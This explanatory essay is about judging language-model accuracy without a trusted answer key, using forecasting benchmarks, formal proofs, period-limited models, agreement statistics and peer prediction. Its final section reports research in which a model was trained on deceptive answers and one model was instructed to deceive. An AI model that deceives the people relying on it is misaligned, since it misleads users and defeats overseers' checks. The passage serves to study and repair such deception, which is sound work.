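An auditor can ask a model about events that have not happened yet, so she does not need anyone to approve her answer key. In June, no encyclopedia, newspaper or expert body has the result of a July election, so a model that answers in June cannot have copied it. The vote count will reveal a mistake about the winner even if people on the left and right both made it. A model also cannot copy the results of an experiment before someone publishes them. A proof or calculation can settle a question immediately.

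### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually give probabilities, and a single event cannot show whether 70% was a good forecast. The Brier score measures accuracy over many events by averaging the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose that seven of ten events happen, and that a model gives all ten the same probability:

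| Forecast each time | Score when the event happens | Score when it does not | Average over the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Saying 90% every time is no better than saying 50%, because the three confident mistakes cancel out everything gained on the other seven events. More generally, if events of some kind happen with probability *p* and the forecaster says *f*, then:

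average Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The second term is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so a forecaster does best on average by reporting its real probability. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, like the logarithmic score used in peer prediction. The first term shrinks only if the forecaster can distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. A model that gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 10% to the other three would score 0.01. A model can therefore score badly because it has little information about the events or because it is poorly calibrated, and post-training can worsen calibration.

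### Models against superforecasters

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests models every two weeks on questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Some of the questions come from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites. A program generates the others from databases, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. The answers become known between a week and several years later.

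For comparison, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting competitions) answered 200 of the questions in 2024. Karger and colleagues scored each group's median forecast. This is a demanding standard because a group's median is usually more accurate than its individual members' forecasts.

| Forecaster in 2024 | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
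| General public | 0.121 |
| Best model, with access to crowd forecasts | 0.122 |
| Best model, without access to them | 0.136 |

About a year later, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The public had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had probably caught up with the superforecasters. Cassi's system uses language models to break a question into smaller ones, search for recent information and produce several forecasts, which it combines. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions,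 which often concern one-off events. The database questions, by contrast, suit a machine that can look up many figures quickly.

"Caught up" means that the statistical test could not rule out equal accuracy. For Cassi, the p-value was 0.41, so a gap of that size would be unsurprising between two equally good forecasters. But a small sample can also produce a high p-value when one forecaster is better. Dominus found in *The Copier Line* (2026) that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been resolved by August.

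Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions each side answered, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Preliminary rankings can also change. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one was still ahead in April.

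### Tournament results

Tournaments avoid relying on an old human baseline because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. The professionals finished ahead in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and *AI forecasting in 2026* shows their lead growing from 11 points to 20. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that people were still ahead and projected that models would pass its professionals by mid-2027.

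On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This is strong evidence that the best systems are competitive with skilled people, but weaker evidence that they are better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a forecaster with moderate random error would still beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares earlier AI successes in the Cup to exhibition matches, even though its author works with Preseen, one of the competing AI firms.

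Preseen is also trying to score news pundits on their track records to decide whose views its system should use. This is close to Alvin Goldman's advice on choosing between experts. Scoring pundits this way replaces their reputations with a count of how often they have been right. A developer could do the same for newspapers and agencies.

Some claims that AI has beaten superforecasters come from a different kind of test, in which a model "predicts" events that have already happened. These tests give immediate results, but the model's training text may include the outcomes. Karger and colleagues warn that developers' stated training cutoff dates are often estimates and that post-training can add later information.

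### Copying the crowd

A model can't copy an outcome that doesn't exist yet, but it can copy other people's forecasts. ForecastBench supplies the market's price with each market question. If people pay 36 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the event happens, the price implies a probability of roughly 36%. A model that repeats this figure is relying on the bettors, who may be well informed but may also share a mistake.

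Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst who published his method and code, calculated how well a forecaster would do by copying. ForecastBench now reports scores from 0 to 100, and Epoch AI notes that an uninformed guess earns 50. The formula is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), using a Brier score adjusted for difficulty.

| Forecaster on market questions | Score, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
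| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| A forecaster that copies the price it was given | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The test models did little better than guessing when they weren't given the price, and when they were, they would have scored higher by copying it than by adjusting it. About three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no better than an entry that just copied the price.

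Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market and that none clearly beat it, once he allowed for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price they had seen. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% was "about right".

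*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from a forecasting company, reaches a similar conclusion about general-purpose models. It finds that the superforecasters added at least ten times as much information as the models did.

A model that follows the market may give useful forecasts, but its score alone is little evidence that it can be right when accepted opinion is wrong. An auditor who wants to test for that ability needs to subtract the score that copying the market would have received.

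ForecastBench's original design also used the crowd's latest forecast to score forecasts on market questions that had not yet been resolved. Suppose an event is likely, but the crowd gives it a 20% chance and a model gives it 80%. The model's provisional score is (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36, while a model that copies the crowd scores a perfect 0. The first model gets credit for disagreeing correctly only when the question is resolved. If the event happens, its score improves to 0.04 and the copying model's worsens to 0.64.

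Betting real money is a stricter test, since a trader who agrees with the market price has no reason to expect a profit. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, bets on questions where its system thinks the market is wrong. The company's $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September 2026, according to Hindustan Times. The gain is encouraging, but a few lucky bets could have produced it. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in the history of the prediction market Kalshi. However, the most extreme results among many traders are usually due partly to luck.

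### Predicting experiments

BrainBench tests whether models can predict the results of neuroscience experiments. Each question gives two versions of an abstract from a recent issue of the *Journal of Neuroscience*, one with the real result and one with an altered one. Human experts choose the version they think is real. For a model, a program calculates the perplexity of each version, which measures how improbable the text is under the model, and counts the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) gives an example in which the real abstract has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered one 2.173. The model therefore gets the question right, and the difference of 0.714 is the measure of its confidence.

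*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) found that models predicted results more accurately than the experts, and that a model with extra training on neuroscience papers did better still. The models were more likely to be right when they were confident.

This result is weaker evidence of accuracy than a correct election forecast. Scientists often share their findings before a journal publishes them, so a "recent" result may have been in a model's training data. The altered abstracts could also contain signs of rewriting that a model detects but an expert misses. BrainBench also counts the published result as correct even if it was a fluke that another laboratory could not repeat. A model could therefore do well by learning what neuroscience journals tend to publish, which is not always true.

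*Beyond Human-Like Processing* reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench. This doesn't make their choices less accurate, but it suggests that a model can score highly without reasoning as a neuroscientist would.

Replications could provide a better test. In a replication, researchers repeat a published experiment to see whether they get the same result. If half of a set of published findings fail to replicate, a model that predicts every finding will replicate will be right only half the time, and so will a model that predicts every finding will fail. To do better, a model has to identify the findings that respected journals got wrong. The auditor would need to record the model's predictions before the replications began, so that leaked results could not influence them.

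An auditor can also invent the world that the model investigates. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British research agency ARIA, describes an attempt to test whether AI systems can discover new rules or only rework what they have seen. The rules of an invented universe should not appear in any book or article, so a system has to infer them from its own experiments. The people who wrote the rules know the right answer for certain. However, success in such a universe may not carry over to real laboratories, where equipment fails and measurements are noisy.

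Claims that go beyond a model's training text need some outside check. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) argues that discoveries and hallucinations both lie on a frontier of plausible conjectures. A model that generates new ideas will probably produce some of each, and comparing them with its training text can't fully separate the two.

### Proof and calculation

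In mathematics, a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Someone writes the claim and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, checks whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The program applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a famous mathematician, an amateur or a language model. Anyone can rerun the check instead of trusting the person who first ran it.

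A checked proof can show that a model's claim is true even if every textbook contradicts it, and a checked disproof can show that the claim is false. A model's failure to find a proof doesn't settle the question, because the claim may be true but hard to prove.

*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, calls deduction the only kind of reasoning that guarantees truth. To rely on that guarantee, a person still has to accept the axioms, trust that the proof assistant has no serious bugs, and confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. The last step is probably where most problems arise. For example, Lean can prove that 3 − 5 = 0, because subtraction on its natural numbers stops at zero. The proof is correct, but the result is false for ordinary subtraction. Checking the statement takes some expertise, though much less than checking a long proof.

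Statistics can similarly be checked by recalculating them, which removes the need to trust whoever analysed the data, but not whoever collected it. If a report gives the number of votes as 600 and the number of registered voters as 1,000, anyone can confirm that turnout was 60%. A model's answer of 60% is then correct even if a respected newspaper printed 66%. But if 200 people on the register had died or moved away, turnout among the remaining 800 was 75%, and recalculating would not reveal this. Someone would have to visit the addresses or compare the register with other records.

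Researchers can test a formula by calculation before anyone is able to prove it. Anthropic (2026) describes work in theoretical physics in which people chose a problem and a model from OpenAI found a simple formula to replace complicated expressions. A physicist could put the same numbers into the old expressions and the new formula and compare the results. A single mismatch would refute the formula, but it would still need a proof even if every result matched.

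### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can test a model's predictions without waiting for new events if they train it only on text written before a certain date. Later events are then missing from its training text, but researchers already know how they turned out. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, trained on text from 1700 to 1913.

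A tester can use such models to check whether a model can be more accurate than its sources, by asking about mistakes that experts of the time accepted. For example, from the 1920s until 1956, biologists generally believed that humans have 48 chromosomes, when the correct number is 46. The tester could ask a 1930 model how confident it is that the number is 48. She would also need to ask about claims from the same period that turned out to be correct, because otherwise a model that gave every claim low confidence would score well. She could also train one model on the period's encyclopedias and leading journals and another on a wider selection of text from the period, to see which is wrong less often.

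Levine and colleagues measured the surprisal of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events under their model, talkie. Surprisal is higher for text that a model gives a lower probability. It rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise with 2,344 events from Wikipedia, while surprisal under an ordinary modern model stayed fairly flat. This suggests that the cutoff dates mostly worked. It is weaker evidence of whether the models could predict the right events, because a description of a later event may have high surprisal just from containing words that did not exist in 1930.

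Luo and colleagues also tested what the models knew about events before their cutoffs. The conversational version of talkie gave the right year and some further correct information for 34.5% of the events, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%. These models are therefore too weak for us to learn much from their wrong answers about the future. The test also reintroduced modern sources, since it took its dates from Wikipedia and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to filter the events and grade the answers.

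Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a "modern twin", a model of the same design that they trained on recent web pages with the same amount of computation. An ordinary modern model would have been a misleading comparison because it has more and cleaner text to learn from. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The researchers suspect that poor scans of old books explain some of the rest. In one experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books.

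Later information can also leak into the training text. Levine and colleagues found that talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, even though its answers about the future describe a second world war as doubtful and 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. TypewriterLM's answers included information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to volumes in long-running series, which may carry the series' start date instead of their own. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that 19% of the documents in one model's supposedly pre-1424 Chinese text contained eighteenth-century editing.

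Post-training can introduce modern ideas too. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers, and they acknowledge that the judging influenced talkie's behaviour. Luo and colleagues were stricter, building their training answers from old documents and using only words from the source passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

Such leaks are a serious problem because they make a model seem more accurate than its sources. If talkie gave the number of human chromosomes as 46, the most likely explanation would be a modern footnote in an old book. A tester could look for leaks by asking about details that nobody could have guessed, such as the names of later presidents. Correct answers to these questions would be a reason to distrust the model's correct predictions.

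A harder version of this test would require the model to make a discovery. Levine and colleagues mention that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *LLMs can't jump* expresses doubt that it could, arguing that Einstein relied on imagined physical experience that no text contained. The models trained on old text so far are much too weak to settle the question.

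### Disputes that no outcome will settle

Most claims that lead people to accuse a chatbot of bias will never have an outcome to compare with a forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes forecasting benchmarks for including questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings. Benchmark writers favor these questions because they resolve quickly and clearly. A model's accuracy at predicting podcast rankings is weak evidence of whether it is right about the origin of COVID-19.

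Even when an event happens, someone has to report it. ForecastBench takes some of its outcomes from Wikipedia and others from databases of protests or economic figures. A model can't copy a figure that nobody has published, but it can learn the reporting habits of the agency that will publish it. If a government always reports unemployment as two points lower than it is, a model that predicts the official figure will score better than one that predicts the real rate. Market prices and independently observed election results are less vulnerable to this problem. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) moves the questions into a simulated world, where a program can record exactly what happened.

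A good forecaster may also be poor at other kinds of question. *AIA Forecaster* argues that searching for information is probably the most important part of forecasting, but a system that is good at finding recent news may have little to search for when asked about a 12th-century war. Forecasting what will happen also differs from explaining why. In Karger and colleagues' original tests, models did especially badly at judging the chances of two events together, with a Brier score of 0.130 for the best model against an estimated 0.076 for the superforecasters. More recently, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. They have probably improved since, but nobody has yet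 shown by how much.

Causal questions are harder both to answer and to score. An auditor can wait to see whether employment falls after a city raises its minimum wage. If it does, she still won't know whether the increase caused the fall, because she can't observe the same city in the same year without it.

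## Estimating accuracy from agreement among models

When no outcome will ever settle a question, an evaluator can put it to several models and compare their answers. Two models that give different answers to a yes/no question cannot both be right. With some further assumptions, she can estimate how often each model is right just from how often the models agree. Medical researchers developed such methods around 1980 because they often had to judge tests and doctors without knowing which patients were really ill.

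### Medical tests without a gold standard

Researchers would ideally check a new medical test against a gold standard, a method that makes no errors, but for many conditions no such method exists or it is too expensive or risky to use. *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that researchers can instead estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests by giving both to people in two populations, one of which has a higher rate of the disease. The six unknowns are each test's false positive and false negative rates and the share of people with the disease in each population. The results divide each population into four groups, which are people positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. The size of the fourth group follows from the other three, so each population provides three independent figures, and two populations provide just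 enough to solve for the six unknowns.

The calculation assumes that each test works equally well in both populations and that the tests' errors are independent, meaning that when one test misses a case, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often doctors err when several assess the same patients, such as five anaesthetists rating fitness for surgery. The method first guesses each patient's true condition, for instance by taking the majority view. It then estimates each doctor's error rates as if those guesses were right, and revises the guesses by giving more weight to the doctors who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

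Walter and Irwig (1988) explain in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that, with only one population, at least three observers are needed to estimate all the error rates and the prevalence. In one of their examples, three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three reported it in 34 men, and none reported it in 1,513. The second radiologist was the only one to report it in 59 men, far more than either colleague reported alone.

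The method estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition, and that the three radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the cases. The second radiologist therefore looks the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that the data are also consistent with the first and third having made the same errors, which would make the second look worse than he was.

### Three models and no answer key

Language models can take the place of the radiologists. Suppose three models answer the same yes/no questions. Half of the correct answers are "yes", and each model does equally well on both kinds of question. Suppose also that their errors are independent, and call their accuracies *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. Models 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong:

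agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Doubling the agreement and subtracting 1 gives a more convenient quantity, *m*:

*m*₁₂ = 2 × agreement − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

The term 2*p* − 1 is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that is always right. The other two pairs give equations of the same form. Multiplying *m*₁₂ by *m*₁₃ and dividing by *m*₂₃ cancels the terms for models 2 and 3:

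(2*p*₁ − 1)² = *m*₁₂ × *m*₁₃ / *m*₂₃

If models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%, the values of *m* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For model 1, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so model 1's accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for model 2 and 70% for model 3.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would mean an accuracy of 10%. Three models that are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time agree exactly as often as these three do. The evaluator therefore has to assume that the models are right more often than wrong. This assumption seems safe for ordinary questions, but less so for a test like TruthfulQA, which targets questions that people tend to get wrong.

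### What a shared falsehood does to the estimates

Now suppose that all three models repeat the same falsehoods on a tenth of the questions and behave as before on the rest. Model 1's true accuracy falls to 81%, because it is right on 90% of the other nine-tenths. But the three pairs now agree more often, on 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8% of the questions, and the formula gives model 1 an accuracy of 90%.

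The damage is worse if model 1 gives the true answer on that tenth while the other two repeat the falsehood:

| | All three repeat it: true accuracy | Estimate | Model 1 gets it right: true accuracy | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81% | 90% | 91% | 72% |
| Model 2 | 72% | 83% | 72% | 87% |
| Model 3 | 63% | 74% | 63% | 71% |

When all three models share the falsehoods, every estimate is about ten points too high, but the ranking is still correct. If only models 2 and 3 share them, model 1 is easily the most accurate, but the method estimates its accuracy at 15 points below model 2's. Like the second radiologist, model 1 looks worse because the other two agree with each other.

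An answer key containing the same falsehoods would have given the models 81%, 82% and 73%. It would also have ranked model 1 second, but only one point behind model 2. Agreement can therefore be a worse guide than an answer key even when the key is faulty, which is when an evaluator most wants an alternative.

Adding a fourth model allows a partial check of the assumption of independence. Walter and Irwig count 15 independent figures for four observers and only nine unknowns, so the six spare figures can be used to test whether the assumption fits the data. But the check can easily miss shared falsehoods. Suppose four models all give the same false answer on a tenth of the questions and are each right 90% of the time on the rest. The method would estimate their accuracy at 91% instead of 81%, and would predict that all four agree on 68.9% of the questions. They would actually agree on 69.1%,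 too small a difference for a test of ordinary length to detect.

### How often real models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

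Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so shared errors may become more common as models improve. A few pairs made almost identical mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

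Newer models still share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6%, or about one question in 60. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on only about one question in 33,000, even if each model had been wrong half the time.

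Models can also be confident in the errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found six that all four models got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

These findings do not prove that the models learned their mistakes from the same text. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two students who had never met would often choose the same one. Some questions are also harder for everyone. Medical tests have similar problems, according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. Two tests may measure the same substance, and all the tests may be more likely to miss mild cases. The estimates are unreliable whenever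 errors are not independent, whatever the cause.

All of these measurements also use an answer key to identify errors. When models agree on an answer that contradicts the key, the key may be wrong, as it was in almost a quarter of such cases in the audit of cybersecurity benchmarks. The rates of shared error therefore probably count some correct answers as errors. They also omit any received errors that the models share with the key, which are the errors an evaluator would most like to find.

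Shared errors also affect judge models. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers to grade the others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer. They underrated more accurate models because they could not give credit for right answers to questions they got wrong themselves.

### Adding outside evidence

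*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves a general limit on what we can learn from agreement among models that label items, for example by marking claims as true or false. If the models' errors may depend on one another in any way, the labels are compatible with any share of true claims from 0% to 100%.

Any proposed share of true claims is consistent with the labels, because the models might produce the same mix of labels for true claims as for false ones. The labels would then carry no information about truth, and the labels alone cannot rule this out. Assuming that models label true claims "true" at least as often as false ones does not help, because the two rates could still be equal.

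Outside evidence about the models' accuracy does help. Suppose a judge model marks 70% of a chatbot's claims as true. In a separate check on claims with known answers, it recognised at least 90% of the true claims and at least 80% of the false ones. If it does as well on the chatbot's claims, Chen and colleagues' formula puts the share that are really true between these limits:

lowest share = (0.7 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.8 = 62.5%

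highest share = 0.7 / 0.9 = 78%

This calculation does not require errors to be independent. But it relies on a small set of claims with known answers, and those answers may themselves have been accepted on the authority of a source. An evaluator could avoid this by choosing claims about election results, calculations and proofs. She would then have to assume that the judge is about as accurate on disputed claims as on these. That assumption is doubtful if the judge learned about the disputes from one-sided text.

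*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) tries to do without known answers by modelling which judges depend on one another, so that it does not give their agreement too much weight. This should help if two of five judges are nearly identical. It seems much less likely to help with a mistake that all five make, because their agreement would look the same if they were all correct.

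*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study of medical tests, found that wrongly assuming the tests' errors were independent biased the estimates of accuracy, but was still much better than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard. The same may not be true of language models. The answer keys of carefully made benchmarks are probably right on well over 90% of their questions, which is better than many medical tests, and the models' errors may be more closely related than those of medical tests.

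### A minimum error rate from disagreement

If only one answer to a question can be right and five models do not all give the same answer, at least one of them is wrong. This conclusion is more modest than one drawn from agreement, but it requires no assumption about independence.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov (2026) asked five models to label 1,000 claims as True, Mostly True, Misleading or False. People had submitted the claims to Lenz, the fact-checking company Jordanov runs. The models were not unanimous on 67% of the claims. At least one of the five answers to each of those claims was wrong, so the models' average error rate was at least 67% ÷ 5, or about 13%.

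The full pattern of answers gives a higher minimum for the number of wrong models. If three models give one verdict and two give the opposite, at least two are wrong.

| Verdicts | Claims | Fewest wrong answers per claim | Fewest wrong answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 328 | 0 | 0 |
| Four agree | 224 | 1 | 224 |
| Three agree | 316 | 2 | 632 |
| No three agree | 132 | 3 | 396 |
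| Total | 1,000 | | 1,252 |

The models gave 5,000 answers, so at least 25% were wrong. Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), a follow-up with the same title published in *Beyond Benchmarks*, used newer models with web search and a scale of five verdicts. The models were not unanimous on 63% of 997 claims, and the same calculation gives a minimum error rate of 23%. Because the scales differ, the two figures cannot be compared to see whether models improved.

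Many of these errors may be trivial, since reasonable people could disagree about whether a claim is True or Mostly True. A stricter count would include only answers at least two categories away from the correct one. For 211 claims in the first study, at least one model rated the claim True and another rated it False, so at least one of them was that far off, whatever the correct verdict was. The minimum rate of such errors is therefore about 4%, and a similar calculation for the follow-up gives about 2%.

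Lenz has a commercial interest in showing that people should not rely on a single chatbot, but it published the models' verdicts on every claim, so anyone can repeat the count.

These minimums don't count mistakes that all the models share, so such mistakes can't make the minimums too high and only widen the gap between them and the real error rates. The minimum is also of little use for judging individual models. In the follow-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research gave the same verdict on only 49% of the claims. At least one of them must therefore have been wrong on more than a quarter of the claims, but the figures don't show which one.

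### Rating websites and models by inferred correctness

An evaluator can also use agreement to rate the sources that models learn from. Search engines have traditionally ranked a page partly by how many other pages link to it, which is a measure of reputation. In 2015, researchers at Google proposed Knowledge-Based Trust, a method that rates a website by how many of its facts seem correct.

Software first extracts simple statements from web pages, such as a person's nationality. The method initially assumes that websites are fairly accurate and works out the most probable value for each fact. It then re-estimates each site's accuracy from those values and repeats the process, much as Dawid and Skene did with doctors. It also estimates how often the software misread a page, so that those errors don't lower the website's rating. The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts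 and rated 119 million web pages. Popular gossip sites tended to have many links from other sites but low ratings for correctness.

Rating websites by the correctness of their facts seems better than counting links, because an obscure website can earn a high rating by being right about facts that other sites confirm. A developer could use such ratings to select training data without deciding in advance which publishers to trust. But the method still infers correctness largely from agreement, so if thousands of websites have copied a mistake, a site that corrects it will probably get a lower rating.

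In 2024, researchers at IBM suggested ranking language models in groups of three. Each model compares the answers of the other two, and a model comes last if both others rate its answers as the worse of the two. The idea is that an expert and a moderately knowledgeable person can both recognise a novice. Repeating the comparison with different groups of three produces a full ranking. But two models that share an error may both mark down a third for contradicting it, as happened to model 1 in the earlier example.

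*Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead tries to identify which models are experts on a particular question. Its method, FEWL, scores an answer by how closely it resembles the answers of several reference models, giving more weight to the apparent experts. To find these experts, FEWL has a language model write wrong answers, such as "Watermelon seeds are poisonous", and then correct each one. A reference model gets more weight if its answer is closer to the corrected answers than to the wrong ones.

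FEWL also lowers an answer's score if it resembles what the reference models say about similar but different questions. For example, the primary colours are red, yellow and blue in traditional painting but red, green and blue on a digital screen. A model that gives the screen colours for painting is probably answering by association.

FEWL costs less than 30 cents per 1,000 answers. Wei, Yao and colleagues prove that the best model receives the highest expected score, but the proof again requires a form of independence. Once the best answer is known, a reference model's answer must give no further information about the answer being evaluated. This condition would fail if the two models had learned the same misconception.

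Another difficulty is that the intentionally wrong answers may be correct. Suppose a model trained on text from 1950 has to write a wrong answer about the number of human chromosomes. Its own answer would be 48, so it might write 46, which is correct, and then "correct" it to 48. FEWL would then give less weight to a reference model that had correctly answered 46. FEWL should therefore work best on mistakes that the model writing the wrong answers can already identify as mistakes.

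### Rewarding answers that help to predict others

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other people's answers. Researchers designed it to encourage honest replies when nobody could check them. An influential early version is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. People give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a reward if it is more common than people predicted.

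Suppose 60% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and 40% correctly say that it is not. Those who are wrong expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who are right expect many people to disagree because they know the mistake is common. If people predict on average that 20% will say no, then "no" is twice as common as predicted and scores ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.7, while "yes" scores ln(0.6/0.8) ≈ −0.3.

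A minority answer can therefore win, which is impossible in a majority vote. But the method works only if some people know both the right answer and the popular mistake. If everyone believed that Philadelphia was the capital, the method could not detect the error.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. In each round, one model acts as the source, whose answer the method is scoring. Another acts as the target, which has answered the same question. A third, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's answer. The source's score is:

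log Pr(target's answer, given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 20% to 60%, the source scores log(0.6/0.2) = 1.1. If a misleading answer lowers it from 20% to 10%, the source scores log(0.1/0.2) = −0.7. A program repeats this for every combination of source, target and expert, then averages each model's scores as a source.

A source gets almost no reward for giving an answer the expert already expected. Qiu and colleagues argue that the method also favours knowledgeable models, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make. A less knowledgeable model cannot predict a more knowledgeable model's answers in the same way.

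### The honesty theorem

Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone else answers honestly, no model can expect to gain by lying, so honest answers form an equilibrium. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The proof assumes a shared prior: before seeing any answers, all the participants and experts agree on the probability of each possible combination of answers.

Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic because developers may train models on different data. They prove a second theorem that allows priors to differ if there are many participants and experts and their priors are independent draws from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, so a model's expected gain from lying is small.

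Since an honest model can still be wrong, the theorems support a conclusion about accuracy only if the models' own answers are mostly right.

### Small experts and large models

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then tried to repair it with peer prediction. Four copies of the ordinary model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions, and a model with 0.135 billion parameters served as the expert. The researchers used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones.

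This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary judge model, even one with 7 billion parameters. The expert was probably far too weak to answer many of the questions itself, so the result suggests that a weak model can help supervise a stronger one.

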